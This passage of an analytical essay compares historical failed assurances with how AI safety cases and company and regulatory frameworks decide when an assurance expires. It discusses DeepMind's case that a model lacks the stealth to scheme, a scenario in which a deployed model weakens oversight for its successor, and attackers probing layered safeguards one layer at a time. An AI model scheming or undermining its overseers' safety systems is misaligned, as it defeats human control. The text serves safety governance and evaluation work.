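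The Germans' own study of Enigma found a serious weakness in the way operators enciphered the starting position for each message, which they corrected in 1940. They doubted that the Poles had exploited it, because this would have taken either a special machine or a huge amount of work with punched cards. The Poles had built such a machine. When two Polish prisoners volunteered in 1943 or 1944 that their side had read Enigma for years before the war, the Germans decided that this was an old problem and did not pursue it.

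Nobody saw all the evidence. The army officer who held the Polish papers was on bad terms with his counterpart at the high command and would not show them to him. The navy apparently never heard of them. In August 1943 an agent in Washington reported that the Americans were reading orders to U-boats, and Allied forces turned up at every U-boat rendezvous for about a week that month. The navy blamed radar and traitors. Ratcliff's *Search for Security* found that the navy's investigators used flawed methods and would not seriously consider fairly obvious signs.

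The mathematicians best able to find weaknesses in the German army's ciphers had little chance to look for them. Weierud and Zabell (2019), in *German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII*, quote one of them, Dr Fricke, who said that he and his colleagues wanted to attack the army's own messages as they would an enemy's, but never saw any. When they warned in 1942 that all the army's hand ciphers (those used without a machine) were solvable, they were told that Germany "had won all her battles so far" with them. This reply relied entirely on past success, which could not rule out that the enemy had only recently learned to read the ciphers, or was about to.

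Allied secrecy made the German inquiries into Enigma's security harder. Commanders could act on a decrypted message only if something else, such as a prisoner's statement or a fix on a radio signal, could explain how they knew. In 1970 a former head of German naval codebreaking still maintained that Enigma had been secure, partly because he thought the Allies would have boasted of breaking it. Their silence would have been good evidence only if the British had more to gain from boasting than from keeping the secret. Britain admitted in 1974 that Enigma had been broken.

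Meyer disputes the usual view that the Germans were complacent. From 1943 they spread their messages over many more keys, tightened their procedures and kept the most secret material off Enigma, which made the codebreakers' work harder. But they completely trusted a teleprinter cipher that the Allies were also reading.

A new kind of Enigma wheel was ready for production in February 1943, but officials put off deciding whether to produce it because they still considered the machine secure. In 1944 the navy told a lieutenant named Hans-Joachim Frowein, who had never worked on Enigma, to look for weaknesses. Within six months he showed how to break it using a short stretch of known text (25 letters according to Weierud and Zabell, 50 according to Meyer). If the navy had given him the job in 1939, it might have had time to act on his findings.

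### MD5 and SHA-1

Academic cryptographers treat breaking algorithms as part of their field's work. They expect most algorithms to be broken eventually, and they earn reputations by being the first to break one and publishing the result. This practice has worked well for the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. When a company digitally signs software, it signs the fingerprint rather than the whole file. If a forger can make a harmless file and a harmful one with the same fingerprint, which cryptographers call a collision, a signature on the first also fits the second. Collisions must exist because there are more possible files than fingerprints, so the assurance depends on nobody being able to find one.

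| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 1992 | 1995 |
| Early published attack | 1996, on its main component | 2005, in theory |
| First collision | 2004 | 2017 |
| Demonstrated forgery of an identity | 2008 | 2020 |
| Known use by real attackers | Discovered in 2012 | None |

The cryptographer Hans Dobbertin published an attack on MD5 in 1996 and advised people to switch to another hash function. In 2004, Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced real collisions. In 2008, another team used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate any secure website. They could do this because a commercial certificate authority was still signing certificates with MD5.

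In 2012 investigators found a spying program called Flame that carried a forged Microsoft signature, so computers accepted it as an official update. Microsoft had overlooked one licensing service that still relied on MD5. Flame had been active since at least 2010, and its makers had used a collision method that differed from the published ones, so somebody had been doing advanced research on MD5 in secret. Public researchers had given 14 years' warning by then, but their work could not show what spies were able to do.

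Those responsible for SHA-1 responded better to their warning. The 2005 attack cut the work of finding a collision from 2⁸⁰ steps to 2⁶⁹, about 2,000 times fewer but still too many to carry out. The US standards institute, NIST, already had a family of replacements, SHA-2, and in 2006 it told government agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures after 2010. It also held a public competition for another replacement with a different design, in case attacks weakened SHA-2 too. Google's Chrome browser stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates for public websites in January 2017. A month later, researchers at Google and a Dutch institute published two different documents with the same SHA-1 fingerprint.

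Twelve years was just long enough for the web to stop using SHA-1. Many other products were slower, and NIST's deadline for removing it from the last government systems is the end of 2030. A published attack and a free replacement are not enough to retire an old algorithm, because somebody first has to find every place that uses it.

### The findings of December 2026

Some of the cryptography now in use is at an earlier stage of the same process. Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that each company, while testing unreleased models, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. Because these flaws lie in the mathematics itself, they were there from the start. As at Fukushima, people had learned something new about the danger of a system that had not changed.

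NIST's post-quantum standards are available as a replacement. Cryptographers designed them to resist future quantum computers, and they rest on different mathematics and do not share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to switch their systems several years from now, but will now do so in the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems.

On 2 December the NSA told operators of US national security systems to list the public-key algorithms they use, which let strangers set up a secure connection or check a signature, and to replace them faster. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for those systems must meet the new standards from 1 January, and that an executive order had already moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has kept its existing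 deadlines of 2031 for the highest priorities and 2035 for everything else.

Outsiders cannot easily judge which of these timetables is right, because the important facts are secret. The companies have not named the algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. The NCSC's chief technology officer confirmed that the discovery is new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the officer would not identify the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer. The remedy suggests that the weaknesses affect public-key algorithms, but it is unknown how much an attack would cost or whether anyone else has found one.

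The secrecy is reasonable because publication would help attackers before most organisations could switch. But a hospital or bank deciding how much to spend on switching next year must take the assurance of "no immediate threat" on trust. Two companies found weaknesses within a few months, so a third party might too, and a hostile one would keep them secret. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to read later. A new algorithm cannot protect data they have already copied, which is another reason to switch quickly.

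Days before the joint statement, Anthropic also published separate research on how a quantum computer might attack two of the post-quantum replacements, the ML-KEM and ML-DSA standards. The method is far from practical. An IBM cryptographer quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* said it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Still, Otto quotes Anthropic as "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had reported a much stronger attack on HAWK, a newer signature scheme that no production system depended on.

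The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks AI has become good at this work at almost the best possible time, because the world is choosing new algorithms anyway. A flaw in HAWK does little harm now but would have done a great deal after ten years of use. Officials and vendors advise building systems in which engineers can quickly replace any algorithm, including the new ones.

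### Bacteria and antibiotics

Bacteria defeat antibiotics without intention or understanding. A large infection contains billions of cells, and chance mutations will have made a few of them resistant to a given drug. The drug kills the others, and the survivors multiply. Many bacteria can also pass resistance genes to their neighbours, even those of other species, much as jailbreaks spread between users.

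Opponents can overcome a defence quickly. By the time penicillin came into general use in the mid-1940s, scientists had already found bacteria that could destroy it. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from about one in seven in 1946 to well over half in 1948.

Doctors can slow the evolution of drug resistance in tuberculosis by using drugs together rather than one after the other. About one tuberculosis bacterium in a million resists isoniazid, and about one in 100 million resists rifampicin. An infected lung may contain a billion bacteria, so isoniazid alone would leave about 1,000 alive. If the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one bacterium in 100 trillion resists both drugs, so using them together would probably leave none alive. If doctors use isoniazid first, the survivors can grow back to a billion before they meet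 rifampicin, and about ten of them will resist that too. Layered safeguards on an AI system have a similar weakness if an attacker can find out which layer blocked each attempt and work on the layers one at a time.

Laboratories can measure resistance directly by growing bacteria from a patient's sample, exposing them to several drugs and recording which drugs stop the growth. The World Health Organization (WHO) collects these results from national laboratories. Its *Global antibiotic resistance surveillance report 2025* found that about one in six laboratory-confirmed infections in 2023 was resistant to antibiotic treatment. Between 2018 and 2023, resistance rose in more than 40% of the drug and bacterium combinations that WHO tracked.

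These figures are incomplete because nearly half of all countries reported no data for 2023, and many that did report had weak laboratory systems. Where tests are scarce, doctors tend to save them for patients who are very ill or who did not respond to a first drug, which makes resistance look more common than it is. More laboratories would make the figures more accurate, because bacteria do not hide their resistance from tests.

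Replacing an antibiotic is harder than detecting resistance to it. WHO counted 90 antibacterial treatments in clinical development in 2025, down from 97 in 2023, and classed only 15 as innovative. A new antibiotic earns little, partly because doctors sensibly hold it in reserve. A hospital with good surveillance can therefore know that a drug no longer works and still have nothing better to prescribe.

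### Influenza vaccines

Influenza vaccines also face an evolving opponent, but health authorities update them on a regular schedule. Small mutations change the surface of the virus until antibodies against last year's strain no longer bind to it well. WHO therefore meets with specialist laboratories every February to choose strains for the northern winter, and every September for the southern winter.

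The laboratories sequence viruses from patients around the world and test how well antibodies still work against them. They typically take blood serum from ferrets infected with the vaccine strain and repeatedly dilute it by half until it stops blocking the virus. If serum has to be eight times as concentrated to block a circulating virus as to block the vaccine strain, the laboratories treat the two as clearly different. WHO can then recommend a new vaccine strain before most patients or doctors would notice a problem.

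The schedule's weak point is that manufacturers need about six months to produce the doses. In February 2014 WHO kept the existing H3N2 strain for the coming northern winter. Laboratories noticed a changed version of the virus the following month, and by the winter it was dominant. WHO recommended a better match for the southern hemisphere in September, but that was too late for the north. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later estimated that the vaccine had reduced the risk of a medical visit for influenza by only 19%, compared with 40% to 60% in better seasons.

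A vaccine can still protect people when laboratory tests show a mismatch. Another changed H3N2 virus spread late in 2025, after WHO had chosen the vaccine strains for that winter. Early British data showed that the vaccine cut the risk of needing hospital care by 70–75% in children and 30–40% in adults. Health authorities need both the ferret test, which gives an early warning, and the hospital data, which show how much protection remains.

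### Visibility, replacement and concealment

The cases differ most in whether the defender could see the defence failing, whether a replacement was ready, and whether the opponent gained by hiding its success.

| Defence | Could the defender see it failing? | Was a replacement ready? | Did the opponent gain by hiding success? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maginot Line | Only once the attack came | No, and there was no reserve | Only before the attack |
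| Enigma | Only through indirect signs | Better designs existed, but came too late | Yes |
| MD5 and SHA-1 | Yes, through published research | Yes | Spies did, researchers did not |
| Cryptography affected in December 2026 | A few insiders can see the weakness, but perhaps not attacks | Yes, but switching takes years | Anyone exploiting it would |
| Antibiotics | Yes, where laboratories test | For some infections | No |
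| Influenza vaccines | Yes | Usually, after about six months | No |

Concealment matters most when interpreting a period with no reported failures. If hospitals test thoroughly and find no resistance, the drug probably still works. But if nobody reports that a cipher is broken, the people reading it may just be hiding their success. A defender with a secretive opponent therefore has to test the defence by attacking it, as academic cryptographers do and as Fricke wanted to.

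The availability of a replacement also seems to affect whether people believe bad news. Weierud and Zabell describe engineers and officials who resisted believing that machines they had already built and issued were insecure, because replacing them would be expensive and embarrassing. WHO can change the strain in the influenza vaccine without admitting a mistake, since everyone expected it to change. But Microsoft's licensing service kept using MD5 even though a replacement was available.

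AI developers' opponents include researchers, who usually report the jailbreaks they find, and criminals, who keep theirs secret. A developer can often replace a filter within days, much faster than an army could replace its cipher machines, but it first has to learn that the filter has failed.

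## How developers and regulators decide when an assurance expires

Few safety assurances for AI systems have an expiry date. A developer usually relies on an assurance until a rule requires a review or somebody points out that the assurance no longer holds. The rules differ in what triggers a review and in who must notice the trigger, which under most of them is the company that sells the model.

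### A safety case without an end date

In 2025 Google DeepMind published one of the most detailed public safety cases for an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model knowingly and covertly pursues a goal its developer did not intend. In it, Phuong and colleagues argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth (the ability to get round oversight unnoticed) and situational awareness (knowledge of what it is, where it is running and who oversees it). They ran five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness and concluded that the model had too little of either to cause severe harm by scheming, although lacking just one would have been enough to rule it out.

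Six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months on the case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they commend DeepMind for laying out its argument unusually clearly and for releasing the tests. But they could not find out how long the case was meant to remain valid or what would cause it to expire.

DeepMind comes closest to stating when an assurance expires, in the model card it publishes to summarise a model's test results. It sets an alert threshold some way below each dangerous level of ability. If a model stays under the threshold, DeepMind assumes that no model it builds before the next regular round of tests will reach the dangerous level.

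Suppose a test scores models from 0 to 100, the dangerous level is 90 and the alert threshold is 60. If scores rise by five points a month, a model just under the threshold has successors that reach 90 after six months, so testing every six months is just enough. In general, the time between tests must be no longer than

(C − A) / g,

where C is the dangerous level, A the alert threshold and g the gain per month. If progress doubles to ten points a month, the limit falls to three months, and a developer who still tests twice a year could pass the dangerous level halfway between two tests. The assumption is therefore a forecast of g, and a single test of today's model provides no information about g.

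The reviewers had reason to distrust such a forecast because DeepMind was working to improve the very abilities the safety case relied on the model lacking. Situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a model more useful to customers. The reviewers wanted the case to include an argument about which observed behaviour would invalidate it.

Its other boundaries were also vague. The reviewers could not tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools, memory and safeguards. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by a research team or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. If DeepMind had moved from one to the other, outsiders could not have told whether the case still applied. The reviewers also did not know whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research, in which case the missing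 end date would matter much less.

The review describes one way an assurance can lapse that testing the new model alone would miss. A model already in use could weaken the company's safety systems, either deliberately or because staff relied on it too much, and its successor could then exploit the weakness. The successor's safety case would depend on oversight that worked when last checked but had since weakened.

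### Doubts on the record

The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield and Rushby set out in 2021. Its goal is confidence that no remaining credible doubt could overturn. Reviewers check each step of a safety case's argument for defeaters, which are facts or doubts that would undermine the step if true.

Some defeaters contradict a claim directly. If a log showed that the pharmacy's chatbot had answered 30 of the last 1,000 harmful requests, that would be strong evidence against the claim that it answers fewer than one in a hundred. Others undermine the evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If the supplier trained the model on the pharmacy's test requests, the chatbot may still be safe, but its perfect score no longer gives the managers much reason to think so. Whoever makes a safety case has to answer each defeater with further evidence, change the system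 or the argument, or openly accept the doubt as a small remaining risk.

DeepMind's case left several defeaters unanswered. One of its premises was that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Phuong and colleagues inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need the stealth of a highly skilled human to do so. The reviewers responded with two accidents that required no stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

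CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because its failure cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone, while Knight Capital's loss falls below the $1 billion threshold in the reviewers' own definition of severe harm. DeepMind could reply that its case concerned scheming and that both failures were accidents. But if one bad update can do so much damage, a model with access to the same systems might need to hide very little. This defeater was as strong on the day DeepMind published the case as it is now, so if it succeeds, the assurance never held.

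A defeater that reviewers correctly dismissed can become relevant later. Suppose that before the launch, someone at the pharmacy asked whether attackers could send a forbidden request as a photograph, and the managers dismissed the question because the chatbot could not open photographs. That stopped being true in spring, when the supplier replaced the model. If the managers had recorded the doubt and their reason for dismissing it, they could have searched the record for every answer that depended on the chatbot reading only text.

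### Safety cases connected to live records

Buhl and colleagues wrote that more research was needed on when and how developers should update safety cases after release. In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Cârlan and colleagues (2024) proposed an answer borrowed from the makers of self-driving cars. Under their proposal, the safety case is stored in software that links each claim to the engineering records it depends on. When a record changes, the software finds the claims that might no longer hold and alerts the people responsible for them. The proposal also includes the measurements with thresholds that *UL 4600* recommends. As an example, they applied it to a safety case about cyberattacks.

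Cârlan and colleagues describe the process as semi-automated. A program can easily check that the version number in the test report matches the version in service, that the latest failure rate is under its limit, or that nobody has edited the filter since its last test. But it cannot determine whether the pharmacy's 1,000 requests still resemble what customers ask, or whether one in a hundred was the right limit. It can report that two components changed in the same week, but someone has to work out whether the changes interact. Cârlan and colleagues also stress that the original argument has to be right, because the software would keep a flawed argument up to date without fixing it.

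*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* includes a reusable pattern for systems that change continuously. In the wider scheme, one tool revises the safety case after every round of design or testing and keeps each risk linked to its safeguard and the latest results. A second tool lets a government body or accredited third party check that the evidence is authentic and that the safeguards still work. A public registry keeps the approved versions so auditors can see what changed between them.

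All of this depends on the system's owner learning about changes, and many owners build on a model that another company runs and updates. The pharmacy could fairly easily link its safety case to its own filter, but it could link the case to the supplier's model only if the supplier announced each change. Abraham and Bucknall found that no company they examined lets outsiders fully match the deployed model to its safety report.

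### Calendars and triggers

A rule can call for a new assessment after a fixed period, or it can set a re-evaluation trigger, an event or measurement named in advance that requires someone to re-examine an assurance. Most rules do both. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* are voluntary company policies. The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but California's SB 53 is a law that took effect in January 2026.

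| Rule | Regular schedule | Main trigger between scheduled reviews | Who decides that the trigger has occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | Report every three to six months | A significantly more capable or riskier model | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 version | None fixed | A model or a change in its use that existing reports no longer reasonably cover | OpenAI |
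| Google DeepMind's framework | Regular tests at no fixed interval | A model reaches an alert threshold | Google DeepMind |
| EU Code of Practice | Most capable models every six months, with exceptions; company framework every 12 months | The reasons for accepting the risk are "materially undermined" | The company, which reports to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | Company framework every year | A new or substantially modified model | The company, by criteria it has to publish |

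Anthropic has loosened its testing schedule. Its first policy, in 2023, called for full tests every three months. Anthropic (2026) admits on its page of policy updates that one round finished three days late because staff were improving how they drew out the model's abilities, and says that this made the tests better. In October 2024 the company moved to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had made its teams test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods.

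The 2024 version also required new tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the methods, so tripling both raises it ninefold. This trigger requires tests sooner when progress is faster. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, fourfold growth takes about seven and a half months. If it grows ninefold every six months, fourfold growth takes under four. The current policy follows the calendar instead, so separate updates between reports have to cover any sudden advance.

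Anthropic must publish such an update when it publicly releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has publicly analysed. If it determines that a model used only by its own staff poses significantly greater risks, it must publish within 30 days of that determination, which could come long after its researchers start using the model. Each regular report also has a coverage date, up to 30 days before publication, and need not fully cover anything that happens after that date. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in July 2026 so that its staff could write a thorough report without adding last-minute news.

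OpenAI's framework comes closest to describing a lapse explicitly. It applies to a change in how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further, if the change means that the earlier report on the model's abilities or safeguards is "no longer reasonably applicable". This would cover the pharmacy's move from typed text to photographs, but not clearly a new jailbreak, which changes neither the model nor the conditions OpenAI sets for its use.

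The first version of DeepMind's framework, in May 2024, also set numerical targets, aiming for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. Later versions refer to regular testing and rely on the alert threshold to give enough warning.

### What regulators require

Under the EU's Code, a company must explain before releasing a model why it accepts the model's risks, and describe the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update its safety report. This is close to what the reviewers wanted from DeepMind, but it depends on the AI Office, which receives the reports, noticing if a company lists only unlikely conditions.

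Companies that follow the Code also run quick tests at trigger points they choose, such as after a certain amount of training or before more people get access. If a company deliberately changes a model, it must finish a new full assessment before customers get the changed version. If something else undermines the old assessment, such as an incident or a discovery about the tests, the company has a "reasonable" time to update it.

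A company can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. At Fukushima, an exception for unchanged plants would have let the operator skip a review even as knowledge of tsunamis changed. A company that skips the update must still respond if the reasons behind its assurance are undermined, but it has to notice the problem without a scheduled review.

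California's law requires a large developer to publish a framework and, when it releases a new or substantially modified model, a report on that model. Each developer decides what counts as "substantially modified" and must explain in its framework how it decides. Outsiders can then hold a developer to its own definition, but if two developers made the same change, only one might have to report it. Developers must also send summaries to the state of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the state in writing.

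Incident reports give regulators some information that does not depend on a company's schedule. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. But most incidents on California's list involve an injury, a death or a similarly serious event. A developer can lose an assurance without having an incident, for example when it learns that its best safety test has leaked into the training data.

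Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A yearly audit will come too late for many changes to a model, but it could still reveal that a company has been stretching the meaning of "significantly more capable", which is hard to see from a single decision.

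### Changes agreed in advance

Makers of AI medical devices can settle in advance which changes an approval covers. In 2022 Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device, and in December 2024 the FDA issued detailed guidance on these plans for AI devices.

Such a plan has three parts. The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make. It then describes how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release it, and sets the score each new version must reach. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. If the manufacturer follows the plan, it can release the new versions without another application. A change outside the plan will usually need a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

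For example, the maker of a program that detects bleeding in brain scans might have a plan that allows retraining every quarter on scans from new hospitals, provided the program still finds at least 95% of bleeds in a set of scans reserved for testing. The maker would not be allowed to release a retrained version that found only 93%. The plan also would not cover extending the program to detect tumours, whatever its score.

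Congress also addressed one weakness that the metal hip implants exposed. When another company claims that its new device is equivalent to one with a change plan, it must compare its device with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one the maker has since changed under the plan. Small differences therefore have less chance to accumulate unnoticed.

The FDA's rules come closest of all these to stating exactly where an assurance ends, and an outsider has agreed to the limits before the company has a product to defend. They would be hard to copy for a general-purpose chatbot, because the developer of a large language model often learns what a new version can do only after training it. The scan program has one task and a correct answer for every scan, so its maker knows roughly what retraining should improve. The method would suit parts of an AI product better than the whole. For example,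 the pharmacy and its supplier could agree that the supplier may retrain the filter every month if it still blocks 99% of a secret set of requests, and that any new type of input requires a full assessment.

### Testing a periodic report

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 is a good test of periodic reporting because an outside organisation later examined one of its main conclusions with unusual access. Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The company counts the threshold as crossed if it observes or expects progress at double the earlier rate and AI is plausibly a large part of the cause. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development by the time it crosses the threshold. An assessment that puts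 the company below the threshold therefore affects which precautions it takes.

According to the public version of the August report, AI was speeding up research at Anthropic "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

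METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, assesses the models that Anthropic had on 15 July, the Risk Report's coverage date. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. The public wording was true of the indicator, since 1.97 is less than two. But the estimate is too uncertain for a difference of 0.03 to be meaningful, so the wording left readers more confident than Anthropic's own analysts were.

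METR also estimated in October that the pace of progress was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. This estimate cannot show that Anthropic's August report was wrong when it was written, because conditions changed between August and October. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Anthropic does not have to publish its next regular report until February 2027. Unless it issues an update before then, a reader in early February would be relying on an account of the company's models that is almost seven months old. At METR's estimated pace, that gap would cover nearly 14 months of progress at the earlier rate.

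In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The filing came almost four months after the coverage date and five days after METR's review. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had already concluded from METR's work and the policy's wording that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

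Anthropic had also changed the threshold on 8 July, a week before the coverage date. Under the revised definition, AI would have to raise the overall pace of progress, not just make up for a slowdown from other causes. The company explained that it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this hard to define in measurable terms. That is a fair reason, and nothing suggests that the revision decided the August result. Still, if a company can redefine a trigger shortly before checking it, outsiders need to see the result under both definitions.

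The policy also did not guarantee an outside check. It requires a full external review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers models that Anthropic itself believes have crossed this threshold. Anthropic believed its models had not crossed it, so METR's examination depended on an invitation. The company's oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also ask for a review.

Reviewers who have only a company's own account can test its reasoning, but they have little chance of noticing evidence it left out. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the part of the August report on misaligned models, is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. For the part on AI research, by contrast, METR spent 11 weeks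 with internal data and interviewed staff.

Readers of METR's work face the same difficulty. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would add to the risk that worries METR. He may be right, but the public then has to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR gains much less from a favourable answer.

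Periodic reports can also reveal a lapse that nobody was looking for. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers, the filters that block help with weapons, had a gap that it did not notice for eleven months, and it revised its earlier view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company revealed much that it did not have to. But the gap must have opened well before the six months that the report covers, and twice-yearly reporting did not reveal it sooner.

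### The argument over reuse

Companies that want to reuse old assessments argue that repeating them takes time from the people best able to find new problems. Anthropic's experience with testing every three months is the clearest example, and its policy also allows a single analysis to cover a broad category of models, so that each release does not need its own. Reassessment can also delay safety fixes. If every change to the pharmacy's filter required a full assessment, the filter would remain vulnerable to the forum trick until the assessment was finished.

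*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, defends looser commitments on the grounds that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain promises it will not follow in practice. A rule that requires new tests every month may produce monthly paperwork that nobody reads.

Some supporters of reusing past evaluations would limit the practice. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a stated scope, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes. If the scope is precise enough, staff can check a new model against it in an afternoon and do a full assessment only if the model falls outside it.

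Critics reply that AI models, unlike aircraft and reactors, change too much between versions for such a scope to remain valid. DeepMind's reviewers, for example, were assessing a product whose maker was trying to increase the abilities that could invalidate its safety case. A scope can also exclude the model people most want to know about. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic's February report made claims only for Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and so did not apply to the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

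Critics also object to companies deciding for themselves when an assurance expires. GovAI welcomes Anthropic's reports but points out that they still rely largely on self-reporting. A company that judges a change to be minor saves money and time immediately, but if the judgement is wrong, other people may be harmed much later. Rodriguez adds that if AI shortens the time between models, there will be less time to verify that each model is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

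Much of this disagreement is about one number. Let p be the probability that a change has made an old assessment wrong, d the chance that a new assessment would find the problem, L the loss it would then prevent, and c the cost of the assessment. Repeating the assessment is worth the money if

p × d × L > c.

Suppose repeating the pharmacy's tests costs £20,000 and would find 80% of problems, and a missed problem would cost £1 million. The tests are then worth repeating if p, the probability that a change has introduced a problem, is above 2.5%. That probability is surely lower for correcting the opening hours and probably higher for replacing the model. For a developer whose model could contribute to a £10 billion disaster, the same calculation gives a threshold of about one in 400,000. Even if the assessment cost £2 million, the threshold would be only one in 4,000.

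A few earlier updates that went well cannot show that the chance of a harmful update is as low as one in 4,000. By the rule of three, that would take about 12,000 harmless updates, all similar to the next one. A developer with so much at stake can therefore rarely justify skipping an assessment by pointing to its record. It needs a reason why this particular change could not have affected the safeguard, for example that the change only corrected a help page the model never reads.

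## How to tell that an assurance has stopped holding

In almost every historical case above, somebody had evidence of trouble well before the worst happened.

| Case | Signal | How early it came | Why it did not lead to action in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5 | Three unprotected number conversions that nobody had checked against the new flight path | During development | The specification left out the flight path |
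| Challenger | An O-ring lost almost twice the calculated maximum | Nine months before the accident | NASA waived its own launch constraint for every flight |
| Boeing 737 MAX | The first crash | Over four months before the second | The FAA relied on a new procedure for pilots |
| Metal-on-metal hips | High failure rates in Australia's register | Three years before the worldwide recall | DePuy blamed surgeons' technique |
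| Fukushima Daiichi | A calculated wave height of 15.7 metres | Three years before the tsunami | Managers doubted the forecast and asked for more study |
| The Ardennes | A map exercise in which German troops reached the Meuse in 60 hours | Two years before the attack | Other officers thought it pessimistic |
| Enigma | Decrypted German messages among captured Polish papers | Over five years before the war ended | Nobody could explain how the Poles had done it |
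| MD5 | A published attack | 14 years before the Flame spying program | Microsoft overlooked one service |
| SHA-1 | A published attack | 12 years before the first collision | Browsers did act in time, but many other products were slower |
| Influenza, 2014 | A changed virus in laboratory samples | Several months before the winter | WHO had already chosen the strain, and new doses take six months |

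Four kinds of signal suggest that an assurance may no longer hold. Someone can discover that an assumption is no longer true before anything goes wrong. On Ariane 5, an engineer could have done this by comparing one number in the program with the new flight path. In a near miss, something fails but luck or a second safeguard prevents the harm, as when Challenger's backup ring held in April 1985. A margin can shrink while the system still passes every test. If a pharmacy allows its chatbot ten failures in 1,000 and successive tests find four, six and eight, each of the two increases is a warning. Finally, an attack can become easier, as when the computation needed to find a SHA-1 collision fell about 2,000-fold.

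Few of the people in the table had decided beforehand what result would make them stop. The others argued about the signal after it arrived, when stopping had become harder. A monitor lets people have that argument early, because they choose a measurement and a threshold before anyone has a reason to dislike the result.

### Counting failures as they arrive

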